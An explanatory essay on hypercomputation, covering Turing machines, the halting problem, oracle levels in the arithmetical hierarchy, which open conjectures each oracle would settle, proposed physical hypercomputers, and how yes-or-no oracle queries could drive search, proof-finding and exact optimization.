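# What hypercomputation would mean for the capabilities of a maximally advanced civilization

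## Halting oracles, hypercomputers and technological maturity

A hypercomputer is a hypothetical device that answers questions no ordinary computer can answer, however fast it runs and however much memory it has. The standard example is whether an arbitrary program ever stops. Nobody has built a hypercomputer, and Arbital's entry *Hypercomputer* rates it as exceptionally unlikely that one will ever be found in the physical universe. Theorists still use the concept to work out what would follow if someone had such a device, in this case a civilization at the limits of technology. What that civilization would gain depends on what ordinary computers cannot do, which can be stated exactly.

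### Turing machines and the halting problem

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that still serves as the definition of ordinary computation. A Turing machine has a tape of squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol. A head sits over one square at a time, and the machine is always in one of finitely many internal states. A finite table of rules fixes everything it does. Each rule specifies, for a given state and symbol, which symbol to write, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to enter next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives an example with two states that writes 0 and 1 alternately forever, moving right after each symbol. Another table, with four working states, adds two numbers written as rows of 1s and then halts.

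A Turing machine's tape never runs out, and its computation may take any finite amount of time. Some Turing machines therefore carry out calculations that would need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply. If no Turing machine can solve a problem, no real computer that works on the same principles can solve it either. The Church–Turing thesis, named after Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, is that a Turing machine can carry out any method that a person could follow step by step with pencil and paper. Logicians have proposed many other definitions of such methods, and all of them have picked out the same class of functions. From here on, "program" and "Turing machine" mean the same thing.

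The halting problem is to determine whether a given program ever stops on a given input. If the program does stop, running it for long enough will show this. But if it is still running after a billion steps, it may stop later or run forever.

No program solves the halting problem in every case. Suppose that a program H did. Given the text of any program and any input, H would always finish and would correctly output "halts" or "runs forever". We could then write another program, D, that contains H. D takes the text of a program P and uses H to find out what P would do if given its own text as input. If H outputs "halts", D goes into an endless loop; if H outputs "runs forever", D stops. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H outputs, so H is wrong. The same argument applies to any other program proposed in place of H.

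The theorem rules out only a single method that works for all programs. Any one program either halts or does not, and software tools can already prove that many practical programs, including some Windows device drivers, always finish. Halting can also be decided, in principle, for a machine with a fixed amount of memory. Such a machine has finitely many configurations, so it must eventually stop or repeat itself, and a large enough observer could wait to see which. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky warned against relying on this, since a machine with a million two-state parts has 2^1,000,000 configurations, a number with about 300,000 digits.

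A problem is *decidable* if some ordinary program answers every case of it correctly and always stops. The halting problem is undecidable.

### Turing's oracle

In his doctoral thesis, published in 1939, Turing considered what a machine could do with help from an oracle, which solves some problem by unspecified means. He stipulated only that the oracle could not itself be a machine. An oracle machine is a Turing machine that can also write a question on a separate tape and get the answer there in a single step.

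Whether an oracle can do more than an ordinary computer depends on which problem it solves. The Alignment Forum explainer *turing machine* contrasts an oracle that computes factorials with one that recognizes halting programs. The factorial oracle only saves time, because any ordinary computer can compute factorials. A *halting oracle* does something no ordinary computer can: for every ordinary program and every input, it correctly returns 1 if the program halts and 0 if it runs forever.

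A halting oracle's one-bit answer can be valuable because the user chooses the program. The program could test the whole numbers in order and halt at the first one with some property that a computer can check. The user would then learn from the answer whether any of the infinitely many whole numbers has that property.

The proof about H and D does not show that a halting oracle is contradictory. The proof works because H is an ordinary program, which makes D an ordinary program too, so H has to be right about D. A version of D that consults an oracle is not an ordinary program, so the oracle's guarantee does not cover it. The same argument does show that no machine with a halting oracle can decide halting for all machines with halting oracles. That would take a second-level oracle, and so on without end.

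"Hypercomputer" is the wider term and covers any device that solves a problem no Turing machine can solve. A device can produce output that no program could generate without solving a problem in this sense. Suppose someone watches a radioactive sample and records 1 for each second in which an atom decays and 0 for every other second. Programs can generate only countably many infinite sequences (one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on), but there are too many possible sequences to number. If the decays are truly random, then with probability one no program generates the sample's sequence. The sample is still useless as a computer because nobody can put a question to it.

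The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* therefore sets conditions for a usable hypercomputer. Its users must be able to read inputs and outputs without error, set it to the question they want answered, and repeat the run. A rule that doesn't refer to the device must determine which output is correct. The device must also be possible to build and must not break down before it finishes. The radioactive sample doesn't qualify because nobody can set it or repeat its run, and no independent rule determines a correct output.

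### Guesses that end up right

No ordinary program can decide the halting problem, but the problem is *limit-computable*. A question is limit-computable if a program that may revise its output changes its answer only finitely many times and ends on the right one, without any signal that the current answer is the last. E. Mark Gold and Hilary Putnam independently studied such programs in the 1960s.

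For the halting problem, the procedure starts with the guess that a given program P never halts, then runs P and changes the guess to "halts" if P stops. The guess changes at most once and always ends up correct, either from the start if P runs forever or from the moment P stops.

No program can calculate, for every program P, a number of steps after which the guess is sure to be final. If one could, we could decide the halting problem by running P for that many steps and reading off the guess, which is impossible. Even if the guess has been "never halts" for a million years, it may still be wrong, and P may halt in the next second.

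A classical theorem shows that the yes-or-no questions a program can settle in the limit are exactly those that a program with a halting oracle can decide. A civilization with such an oracle could therefore get, at a definite moment, the answer that repeated guessing would eventually have settled on, and be certain that it was final.

### Technological maturity

Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, considered a stage at which humankind has acquired most of the capabilities that can already be shown to fit the laws of physics and the limits on matter and energy. The more general idea is *technological maturity*, the state of a civilization whose capabilities are close to the most that physics permits. Nobody has shown that known physics permits a usable hypercomputer, so it isn't among the capabilities Bostrom described. A technologically mature civilization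 might still be able to build one, depending on physics that may still be unknown.

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed the Technological Completion Conjecture, which holds that if scientific and technological work does not effectively cease, a civilization will eventually obtain all important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide. The order in which inventions arrive would then matter little in the long run, because a neglected technology becomes easy to develop once the surrounding science has advanced. Bostrom pointed out that the conjecture could fail, because a physically possible technology might be too hard to develop however long the effort lasted, or a civilization might simply never develop it. A hypercomputer, if physics allows one at all, seems a good candidate for a technology that is too hard to develop.

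Known physics allows enormous computing power. Bostrom's 2003 paper collects some estimates. A design by the engineer Eric Drexler, the size of a sugar cube without its cooling and power supply, would perform 10²¹ instructions per second. A computer with the mass of a large planet might manage 10⁴² operations per second. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated an upper bound of 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second for one kilogram of matter, working on about 10³¹ bits. Bostrom puts a human brain at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, and a simulation of the entire mental history of humankind at 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations in total. The planetary computer could run that simulation using a millionth of its capacity for one second. He treats these estimates of computing power as lower bounds for a mature civilization and leaves the upper bound open, because physics has no complete fundamental theory and new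 phenomena might lift the known limits.

### Huge, endless and beyond Turing

Ordinary computation never amounts to hypercomputation, even in quantities like these. A vast but finite amount of computing, an endless supply of computing, and a hypercomputer differ in which questions they can answer.

In ten billion years, the planetary computer would perform roughly 3 × 10⁵⁹ operations, enough to try every setting of about 197 on-off switches at one operation per setting. It could not try every setting of 200 switches, let alone a thousand, even though the task is decidable and a Turing machine would eventually finish it. Cleverer methods often exist and help far more than extra hardware, but a finite computer of any size still leaves some decidable problems unsolved.

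A civilization that never ran out of time, energy or memory for ordinary computation could compute anything a Turing machine can. It could eventually answer every decidable question, and it would see every halting program halt. For programs that run forever, it would have the guess described above, which would be correct but unconfirmed. It could prove that many particular programs never stop, but no method of proof would work for every program that runs forever.

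A halting oracle, which is a type of hypercomputer, gives the same answer after a finite wait, and if it answers that a program never halts, that answer is final. The table compares what each would establish about three programs just by running them or, for the oracle, by one query.

| | Program that halts after 10²⁰ steps | Program that halts after 10¹⁰⁰ steps | Program that never halts |
|---|---|---|---|
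| Planetary computer, ten billion years | "Halts" | No answer | No answer |
| Endless ordinary computation | "Halts" | "Halts", after an immense wait | A correct guess that never becomes final |
| Halting oracle | "Halts" | "Halts" | "Never halts" |

Quantum computers belong in the top row. They use superposition and entanglement to solve certain problems much faster than any known method on a conventional machine, but a conventional machine can simulate them given enough time and memory, so they solve no problem that a Turing machine cannot. In *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence*, Grabowska and Gunia (2024) call the belief that quantum computers enable hypercomputation a misconception, and attribute the computers' limits to how much information a finite space can hold and how much of a quantum state anyone can read out. Quantum hardware would let a mature civilization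 solve more problems in practice, perhaps many more.

### The physical Church–Turing thesis

The *physical Church–Turing thesis* is the claim that no physical process can compute anything a Turing machine cannot. This goes well beyond what Church and Turing argued in the 1930s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* stresses that they were concerned with people who calculate by fixed rules, and that their arguments do not support a claim about everything in nature. David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram independently proposed physical versions in 1985, both about which physical systems a universal computer can simulate. The version that matters here is weaker and covers only processes that someone could use to compute, so the radioactive sample is not a counterexample.

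The evidence for the modest version is good but not conclusive. Every computing device built so far computes only what a Turing machine can. In 1980, Turing's student Robin Gandy proved that a Turing machine can simulate any mechanism that satisfies four axioms, which express physical assumptions such as a minimum size for parts and a maximum speed for signals. Gandy meant the result to cover deterministic machines that work in discrete steps, and he excluded continuous ones. The result also does not cover some hypothetical machines that exploit relativity. The broader claim about simulating all finite physical systems remains an open question.

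Theorists have proposed several kinds of machine that could compute things no Turing machine can. An accelerating machine would perform each step in half the time of the one before, and so complete infinitely many steps in twice the time of the first. In certain solutions to Einstein's equations, called Malament–Hogarth spacetimes, a computer could run forever along one path while an observer on another path reached, in a finite time, a point with the computer's entire run in its past. Other proposals use closed timelike curves, which are paths through spacetime that return to their own past, though these would also need unlimited storage to go beyond Turing machines. Still others use analog devices, such as neural networks whose connection strengths are real numbers with infinite precision. None of these devices has been built.

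## Which mathematical questions each level of oracle would settle

A halting oracle answers questions about programs, so using one to settle a mathematical conjecture requires finding a program whose halting depends on that conjecture. This is easy for Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A program can go through 4, 6, 8 and so on, try all pairs of primes below each, and halt at the first even number that is not the sum of any pair. The conjecture is true exactly if this program runs forever, so one query to the oracle settles it.

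The program can be very small. BusyBeaverWiki's *Cryptids*, a catalog of Turing machines whose halting depends on hard mathematical problems, lists a 25-state machine for Goldbach's conjecture that comes with a proof of its behavior in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. In October 2026 Google DeepMind got the count down to 21. Another machine in the catalog has 37 states and halts if and only if an odd perfect number exists. (A perfect number, such as 28, equals the sum of its smaller divisors.)

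### The arithmetical hierarchy

Goldbach's conjecture has the form "for all n, R(n)", where R is a property that a program can check for any given n in finite time. Many conjectures need more than one "for all" or "there exists" before the checkable part. The arithmetical hierarchy ranks questions about whole numbers by how many times these two phrases alternate. A level is labelled Σ (sigma) if its questions begin with "there exists" and Π (pi) if they begin with "for all".

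| Level | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Σ₁ | There exists x such that R(x) | Program P halts (after x steps) |
| Π₁ | For all x, R(x) | Goldbach's conjecture |
| Σ₂ | There exists x such that for all y, R(x, y) | There is a last pair of twin primes |
| Π₂ | For all x there exists y such that R(x, y) | There are infinitely many pairs of twin primes |

Only alternations between "there exists" and "for all" raise a statement's level. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) explains that "there exists x, there exists s" is still Σ₁ because the two phrases form a single block. A program can search through pairs of numbers just as it can search through single numbers.

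A problem is at level Δₙ (delta) if its questions can be written in both the Σₙ form and the Πₙ form. Δ₁ problems are the decidable ones, since "yes" and "no" answers both have finite evidence, and a program can search for both kinds at once until it finds one. The halting problem is Σ₁ but not Δ₁. A run that stops is finite evidence for "yes", but "runs forever" is a claim about infinitely many steps.

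The levels rank questions by their form, and a conjecture can have several equivalent forms. An oracle for the conjecture's level as stated is sure to be enough to settle it, but a mathematician may later find an equivalent statement at a lower level, or prove the conjecture.

### The Turing jump and Post's theorem

The Turing jump of any oracle A is the halting problem for programs that may consult A. If we start with no oracle, the first jump gives the ordinary halting problem, and a device that solves it is called a halting oracle. The second jump gives the problem that a second-level oracle solves, and each further jump gives a problem that the previous oracle cannot solve.

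By Emil Post's theorem, a program with the oracle from n jumps can decide exactly the problems at level Δₙ₊₁. That oracle therefore answers every Σₙ and Πₙ question. No weaker oracle could do so, because n jumps produce a complete problem for level n, as Das and Pshenitsyn (2026) note in *Wider systems for linear logic with fixed points*. With a solution to a complete problem, a program can solve every other problem at its level.

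For n = 1, the theorem implies that a halting oracle decides exactly the problems in Δ₂, which are the limit-computable ones. A program with a halting oracle cannot always decide whether a given program halts on every input. That problem has the form "for all inputs there exists a number of steps" and lies outside Δ₂.

### Twin primes, step by step

The twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Equivalently, for every n there is a p greater than n such that p and p + 2 are both prime. Translating this into an oracle query takes four steps.

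1. For a given n, write an ordinary program S(n) that tests n + 1, n + 2 and so on, and halts when it finds a p such that p and p + 2 are both prime.
2. Ask a halting oracle about S(n). If S(n) halts, there is a twin pair beyond n; if not, there is none.
3. Write a program T that has access to the halting oracle. T asks about S(1), S(2), S(3) and so on, and halts at the first one that runs forever.
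4. Ask a second-level oracle whether T halts. If T runs forever, every S(n) halts and the conjecture is true. If T halts, there is a last twin pair and the conjecture is false.

A halting oracle can't do the fourth step, because T is not an ordinary program. A civilization with only a halting oracle could still run T. If there were a last twin pair, T would halt and refute the conjecture. If there were infinitely many, T would run forever, confirming one n after another, and the civilization would be in the same position as someone checking Goldbach's conjecture on an ordinary computer. It could also ask the oracle whether the conjecture has a proof from some set of axioms, since a program can search through all proofs, but a "no" would not show that the conjecture is false.

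The question can also be stated using only an ordinary machine. BusyBeaverWiki lists an 18-state machine, built by Charlie Reams in October 2026, that returns to a marked state infinitely often if the conjecture is true and only finitely often if it is false. Every Π₂ question can be stated this way, as whether an ordinary program does some particular thing infinitely often.

A related theorem, that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most some fixed distance h apart, started one level higher. It has three alternating phrases: there exists an h such that for all n there exists a pair beyond n. Yitang Zhang proved it in 2013 with h equal to 70 million, and specifying h removes the first phrase. Later work reduced h to 246. 新智元 reported in *张益唐孪生素数猜想，被GPT-6破新纪录！* (2026) that the record then fell three times in four days, to 240, 212 and finally 186, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced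 the last proof on September 3, 2026. At least one of the 93 even numbers up to 186 must therefore be the difference between infinitely many pairs of primes. The theorem doesn't establish which, but a second-level oracle could do so with 93 queries, one for each number.

### Collatz and P versus NP

The Collatz conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. As stated, this is Π₂ (for every starting number, there exists a number of steps after which it reaches 1), so one query to a second-level oracle would settle it.

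A halting oracle could settle a good part of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture fails if some starting number leads into a cycle that doesn't contain 1, or if some sequence grows without limit. A cycle is finite, so a program can search for one and recognize it. The claim that no other cycle exists is therefore Π₁, and BusyBeaverWiki lists a 14-state machine that halts if and only if that claim is false. But a program cannot recognize unlimited growth from any finite part of a sequence. Given a starting number, the halting oracle could determine whether its sequence grows without limit, but it could not rule out such growth for all starting numbers at once.

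P versus NP is the question of whether every problem with quickly checkable solutions can also be solved quickly. "Quickly" means in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A quick program for one problem, satisfiability, would yield one for everything in NP. Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether any setting of some on-off switches meets every condition on a given list. The claim that P and NP differ then becomes a statement about whole numbers. For every program M and every exponent k, there is a satisfiability puzzle, of some size s, that M fails to answer correctly within sᵏ + k steps. Anyone can check a particular puzzle by running M for that many steps and comparing the result with an exhaustive search, so the claim is Π₂.

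Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* described the question of whether P equals NP as still open on December 3, 2026, shortly after AI systems had proved an algebraic counterpart. With a halting oracle, a civilization could go through every combination of program and exponent and check whether the program fails on any puzzle within the time the exponent allows. If P equals NP, this search would end by finding a fast program. If they differ, as most researchers expect, it would never end.

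### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann's hypothesis of 1859 concerns the points at which a certain function of complex numbers equals zero. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) gives a plainer version: the number of primes up to n stays within roughly √n of what it would be if each whole number x had a 1/ln(x) chance of being prime. Neither version looks like a search for a single bad number, but an equivalent one does. In 2002 Jeffrey Lagarias proved that the hypothesis is true exactly if every positive whole number n satisfies

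σ(n) ≤ Hₙ + e^(Hₙ) · ln(Hₙ),

where σ(n) is the sum of n's divisors and Hₙ is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. For n = 12 the left side is 28 and the right side is about 28.32. A program can calculate both sides to any precision and halt if the left side ever exceeds the right. *The Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) points out that this turns a deep statement of analysis into a "for all" claim about elementary arithmetic. It is Π₁, and a halting oracle could settle it with one query.

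Researchers have built several machines for that query. Yuri Matiyasevich and Stefan O'Rear's 2016 version has 744 states. Joseph Shunia presented one with 120 states on September 23, 2026, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), and Google DeepMind reached 95 in October.

On November 20, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis, found with Anthropic's models and written in about 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the intended statement, and several separately written checkers had accepted the proof. The proof therefore establishes, without an oracle, that all three machines run forever.

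In a similar earlier case, James Randels's 1965 doctoral dissertation outlined a machine that would halt only if Fermat's Last Theorem were false. Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in 1994, which showed that the machine would never halt. A conjecture's level does not indicate how hard it is to prove. An oracle's advantage is that it would answer every question of the right form, including any whose answer cannot be proved from accepted axioms, but each answer would be only one bit. Alpöge's proof also contains reasons, though Aaronson expects that mathematicians will need years to extract them.

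### Beyond arithmetic

Das and Pshenitsyn describe how the jumps continue past every finite level. An oracle that combines all the finite jumps decides every statement about whole numbers that can be written with "for all", "there exists", addition and multiplication, however many times "for all" and "there exists" alternate. That includes all the conjectures above. This oracle can't solve the halting problem for programs that use it, so the jumps can start again from there.

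Logicians number the further stages with ordinals, which continue past 0, 1, 2 and so on with ω, then ω + 1, and so forth. Stephen Kleene devised a way to code many of them as ordinary numbers. The number 1 codes the ordinal 0, and if a codes some ordinal, 2ᵃ codes the next, so the ordinals 0 to 4 have the codes 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536. A number of the form 3 · 5ᵉ codes an ordinal like ω, which has no immediate predecessor. Program number e must list codes for larger and larger ordinals, and 3 · 5ᵉ codes the first ordinal beyond them all.

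Kleene's O is the set of all valid codes. Deciding whether a number belongs to it is much harder than the definition suggests. Each of the infinitely many numbers that program e lists must itself be a valid code, which may involve further programs with infinite lists. No chain of these references may go on forever. Ruling out endless chains requires considering all infinite sequences of whole numbers, whereas questions in the arithmetical hierarchy are only about individual whole numbers. None of the jump stages that have a code is strong enough to decide O.

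A machine that could keep working after infinitely many steps would be strong enough. In 2000 Joel David Hamkins and Andy Lewis defined infinite-time Turing machines, which run like ordinary ones until they have taken infinitely many steps. The head then returns to the start of the tape, and the machine enters a special state. Each square now holds a 0 if it had settled permanently on 0, and a 1 otherwise. The machine then carries on, through as many further infinities of steps as it needs.

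Such a machine could settle the twin prime conjecture in a single infinite pass. It would search for twin primes and, each time it found a new pair, write a 1 in the first square and then erase it. After infinitely many steps, that square would hold a 1 if and only if there are infinitely many pairs. With more passes, infinite-time machines can also decide all of arithmetic and Kleene's O, but they cannot decide which infinite-time machines halt.

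### The continuum hypothesis

The continuum hypothesis is the claim that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Because it concerns arbitrary sets of real numbers, it is a different kind of question from those that a strong enough oracle would settle.

Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the continuum hypothesis can be neither proved nor refuted from ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, if those axioms are consistent. Gödel showed that any universe of sets contains a smaller one in which the hypothesis is true. Cohen's method, forcing, adds new sets to a universe and can make the hypothesis either true or false in the extended universe. Both constructions leave the whole numbers unchanged.

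Joseph Shoenfield's 1961 absoluteness theorem limits what such changes can affect. It covers every statement about whole numbers, and every statement about infinite sequences of whole numbers in which "for all sequences" and "there exists a sequence" alternate at most once. Passing to Gödel's smaller universe or extending a universe by forcing doesn't change whether these statements are true. Goldbach's conjecture, the twin prime conjecture and P versus NP are all of this kind, as is every question about what an infinite-time Turing machine outputs.

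An infinite-time program written to decide the continuum hypothesis would give the same output before and after forcing, but forcing can switch the hypothesis from true to false, so the program would be wrong in one of the two universes. The ZFC axioms alone therefore cannot prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to any fixed query to the oracles above. A civilization with such an oracle would still have to decide which further axioms to accept, or whether the hypothesis has a definite answer at all, and philosophers of mathematics disagree about that.

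### How far the proposed machines would reach

The exotic machines that theorists have proposed differ widely in strength, and some of them would be no better than a halting oracle.

In David Deutsch's model of time travel, whatever goes round a time loop must come back with the same probability distribution it started with. A computer could use this rule to solve the halting problem. Suppose the loop carries a number t. On each pass, the computer runs a program P for t steps. If P has halted by then, the computer leaves t alone. If not, it tosses a coin and either adds 1 to t or resets it to 0. If P ever halts, every consistent distribution contains only values of t large enough for P to have halted. If P never halts, the only consistent distribution has t equal to 0 with probability 1/2, 1 with probability 1/4, and so on. Someone who reads t and runs P for t steps therefore learns whether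 P ever halts. Scott Aaronson and colleagues proved that a computer with such a loop, if the loop can hold numbers of any size, can decide exactly the problems in Δ₂, the same class that a computer with a halting oracle can decide.

That result led to a question about *postselection on halting*, which means running a randomized program many times and counting only the runs that finish. *What Can Postselection on Halting Decide?* (Farhat and Didehvar, 2026) gives an example that tests whether a program P halts. The randomized program tosses two coins. If both land tails, it outputs 0. Otherwise it runs P and outputs 1 if P halts. If P runs forever, every run that finishes outputs 0. If P halts, every run finishes and, on average, three quarters of them output 1. In both cases, the more likely output among finished runs correctly shows whether P halts.

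Farhat and Didehvar proved that this method also decides exactly Δ₂ if a bare majority is enough. If a clear majority is required, the method is weaker. Let ρ be the smallest allowed share of runs that finish, and a the smallest allowed share of those that are correct. The method is then equivalent to asking n halting questions, all chosen in advance, where n is the largest whole number for which ρ(a/(1 − a))ⁿ ≤ 1. With ρ = 1/4 and a = 2/3, n is 2.

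The bare majority is hard to use. In this construction, a program keeps revising a guess, and each revision halves the right answer's lead. After three revisions, the right answer wins by only 15 to 14. For some problems, no program can calculate how small the lead might become, so a civilization that sampled the finished runs would never know when it had sampled enough.

Relativistic computers could go much further. In a Malament–Hogarth spacetime, one endless run of a computer settles one halting question. Mark Hogarth showed in 1994 that computers in more elaborate spacetimes, where such regions are nested, could settle any question in arithmetic. Philip Welch extended this in 2008 to every problem that the coded stages of the jump can decide. He also proved that each spacetime limits which problems its computers can decide, so no single spacetime would be enough for all of them.

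| Idealized device | What it decides | A question within its reach |
|---|---|---|
| Endless ordinary computation | Δ₁, the decidable problems | Whether one given even number is a sum of two primes |
| Postselection on halting, clear majority (fixed ρ and a) | A fixed number of halting questions chosen in advance | Goldbach's conjecture, if n is at least 1 |
| Halting oracle; Deutsch's time loop with unlimited storage; postselection on halting, bare majority | Δ₂, including all Σ₁ and Π₁ questions | Goldbach's conjecture |
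| Second-level oracle | Δ₃, including all Σ₂ and Π₂ questions | Twin primes, Collatz, P versus NP |
| Nested relativistic computers (Hogarth) | Any arithmetical question, in a suitable spacetime | Statements with any finite number of alternations |
| More deeply nested relativistic computers (Welch) | Any problem at a coded stage of the jump, in a suitable spacetime | Whether any given statement of arithmetic is true |
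| Infinite-time Turing machine | All of the above, Kleene's O and somewhat more | Whether a number is a valid code for an ordinal |

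## Using yes-or-no answers for search, optimization and design

A halting oracle returns one bit per query, but a civilization would often want a longer answer, such as a proof, a design or a program. It can get one by asking the oracle a series of questions, each about whether a program written for the purpose halts.

### Finding a solution bit by bit

Suppose a solution is a string of 256 bits, and an ordinary program can check whether any given string is a solution.

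1. Write a program that checks every 256-bit string and halts if it finds a solution, but loops forever if it finds none. Ask the oracle whether this program halts. If it doesn't, there is no solution.
2. If it does, restrict the program to strings that begin with 0 and ask again. If the restricted program halts, set the first bit to 0. If it runs forever, every solution begins with 1, so set the first bit to 1.
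3. Keep that bit, ask whether any solution continues with 0, and set the second bit in the same way. Carry on until all 256 bits are set.

This takes 257 queries. Checking the strings one at a time could take 2^256 trials, or about 10⁷⁷. At one operation per trial, the planetary computer described earlier would need about 4 × 10²⁷ years to run them all. In *P ?= NP*, Aaronson uses the same method to show that if computers could quickly decide whether such problems have solutions, they could also quickly find the solutions.

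Each of these questions depends on the previous answer, but a small change removes the dependence. For each position i from 1 to 256, the civilization writes a program that checks the strings in numerical order, stops searching at the first solution, and halts only if bit i of that solution is 1. With 256 oracles, it could ask at once whether each of the 256 programs halts. If there is no solution, every answer is 0, and it can detect this by checking whether the string of 256 zeros is a solution. However, Farhat and Didehvar give a proof that a halting oracle can solve some problems only if the user chooses questions based on earlier answers.

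The same method can find proofs. One query establishes whether a conjecture has any proof from ZFC. If it does, the civilization can ask whether there is a proof of at most 1 bit, 2 bits, 4 bits and so on, then find the exact length of the shortest proof by repeated halving. If that length is a billion bits, this takes about 60 queries, and a billion more determine the text bit by bit. An oracle could also find the shortest proof of a theorem that has already been proved, though it might be harder to read than a longer one.

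### The shortest program for given data

*How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (Vitányi, 2020) defines the *Kolmogorov complexity* of a file as the length of the shortest program that can reconstruct it. No ordinary program can calculate this length for every file. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first file with a complexity above a million bits. The short program would then describe that file in far fewer than a million bits, which contradicts the file's complexity.

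The obstacle to finding the shortest program that prints a file is that some shorter program may still be running and might print it later. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) describes a simple way around this with a halting oracle, by going through the programs in order of length, asking which ones halt, and running only those. *The Fertile Steppe* (2025) gives a similar strategy and notes that the number of queries is at most linear in m, the file read as a single number. But m roughly doubles with every extra bit, so a file of a thousand bits could require about 2^1000 queries. Some halting programs would also take far too long to run.

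Asking about many programs at once avoids both difficulties. The civilization can write a program that runs all programs of at most L bits in parallel and halts as soon as one of them prints the file, then ask whether that program halts. For a thousand-bit file, it can find the Kolmogorov complexity with about ten queries using different values of L, and then find a shortest program with one query per bit. It never has to run any of the candidates. If it wants a program it can use, it should add a limit on running time to the question, because the shortest program may be extremely slow.

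An oracle for Kolmogorov complexity would in turn solve the halting problem. One method is to run all programs in parallel until at least one shortest program for each n-bit string has finished. Any program much shorter than n bits that is still running will never halt. If it did halt later, we could use its running time as the time to wait before identifying an n-bit string with no shorter description. The program would then provide a shorter description of that string, which is a contradiction. This method is very slow. Whether a fast one exists depends on details of the definition, and *Limit on the computational power of C-random strings* (2026) addresses a previously open version of the question.

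### When running time stops mattering

None of these query counts depends on how long the programs run. Suppose an ordinary program solves a decidable problem, however slowly. For each bit of its output, the civilization can write a second program that runs the first and halts if and only if that bit is 1. The oracle then gives the output with one query per bit, whether the original program would have finished in a second or in 10¹⁰⁰ years. The civilization still has to write down the question, including all its data, and wait for the oracle's response.

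Exact optimization becomes routine. Consider a neural network that classifies a million images and has a million connection strengths of eight bits each, giving 2^8,000,000 possible settings. About 20 queries find the smallest number of errors any setting makes, by repeatedly halving the range of possible error counts. Eight million more determine a setting that achieves this minimum. The programs used in the queries can simply try every setting.

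Much of an oracle's practical value would therefore lie in problems that are already solvable in principle. How much it would add depends on how well ordinary methods already do. According to *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), AI and other advances already provide most of the good consequences that fast solutions to all such search problems would have, while leaving codes unbroken. Aaronson answers a similar point about good-enough methods by arguing that experience is biased, since people do not attempt searches that look hopeless. One of his examples is a search for a ten-megabyte program that reproduces most of Wikipedia in a reasonable time. If one exists, about 80 million queries would find it, taking two and a half years at one query per second. Good approximations are probably enough for scheduling flights, but searches like this one suggest that the gain from an oracle would still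 be large.

### Endless searches, long answers and bad objectives

Optimization can require more than a halting oracle when there is no limit on the size of a design. Suppose scores are whole numbers, and let s(n) be the best score of any design with n parts. The scores have a ceiling if there is a number B such that s(n) is at most B for all n. Whether such a B exists is a Σ₂ question. For any particular B, a halting oracle can determine whether some design scores higher. The civilization could try B = 1, 2, 3 and so on until it found a ceiling, but if the scores grew without limit, the search would never end. Deciding in general whether a computable sequence is bounded takes a second-level oracle.

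Other answers are finite but too long to store, though a civilization with an oracle can still ask about any part it can specify. The board game Go, for example, has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, while the observable universe has around 10⁸⁰ atoms, so nobody could store a table of the best move in each position. But a player on a full-sized board has at most 362 options per turn, including a pass, so nine yes-or-no queries are enough to find a best move in the current position.

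Specifying the objective is harder, because an oracle does not supply one. Aaronson points out that fast solutions to NP problems would automate only the kinds of creativity whose results a program can quickly check. With a halting oracle, the check can be slow, but a program must still define it. Finding a new Mozart-quality symphony would require a program that recognizes one, and designing a working fusion reactor would require a sufficiently accurate simulation of the reactor, based on laws of physics that the oracle does not supply.

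If the objective is wrong, the oracle optimizes it anyway. The neural network above would make the fewest possible errors on the million images supplied, but might do badly on all others. If a reactor simulation ignored radiation damage to the walls, the best-scoring design might have walls that soon crack. A search for the shortest program that passes a set of tests could return one that exploits a bug in the testing software. A weaker search might never find such a program, but an exhaustive one will return it if nothing shorter passes.

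In the LessWrong discussion *what could one do with truly unlimited computational power*, participants disagreed about how boldly to use such power. One bet that a vast but finite computer would be enough to develop superhuman AI within a day. Another would have waited for months of discussion and unanimous approval from leading experts in AI ethics.

Exhaustive program search also raises a moral worry. Among all programs of up to 100 megabytes, some might simulate conscious minds, including minds that suffer, and running every program would create them. Starting with the smallest programs and stopping at the first success would reduce the number of such minds but might not eliminate the risk. Whether an oracle raises the same worry depends on how it works. Turing left that unspecified, but an accelerating machine or a computer in a Malament–Hogarth spacetime would carry out the computation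 itself, so a single query about all programs up to some length could run every one of them.

### Imperfect oracles

Unlike the ideal device, a real one might accept only programs of up to n bits, including their data. It would then be useless for compressing a long file with no short description, because the question would be too long. It also would not strictly be a hypercomputer, because it could answer only finitely many questions, and some ordinary program contains a table of all the answers, although nobody knows which program that is.

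The table can also be made much smaller. *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited* (2015) uses the fact that knowing how many programs of up to n bits halt is enough to work out which ones do, and this number takes only about n bits to write. Someone who knows the number can run all the programs side by side until that many have stopped, and the rest will never halt. But this could take far longer than any civilization could last.

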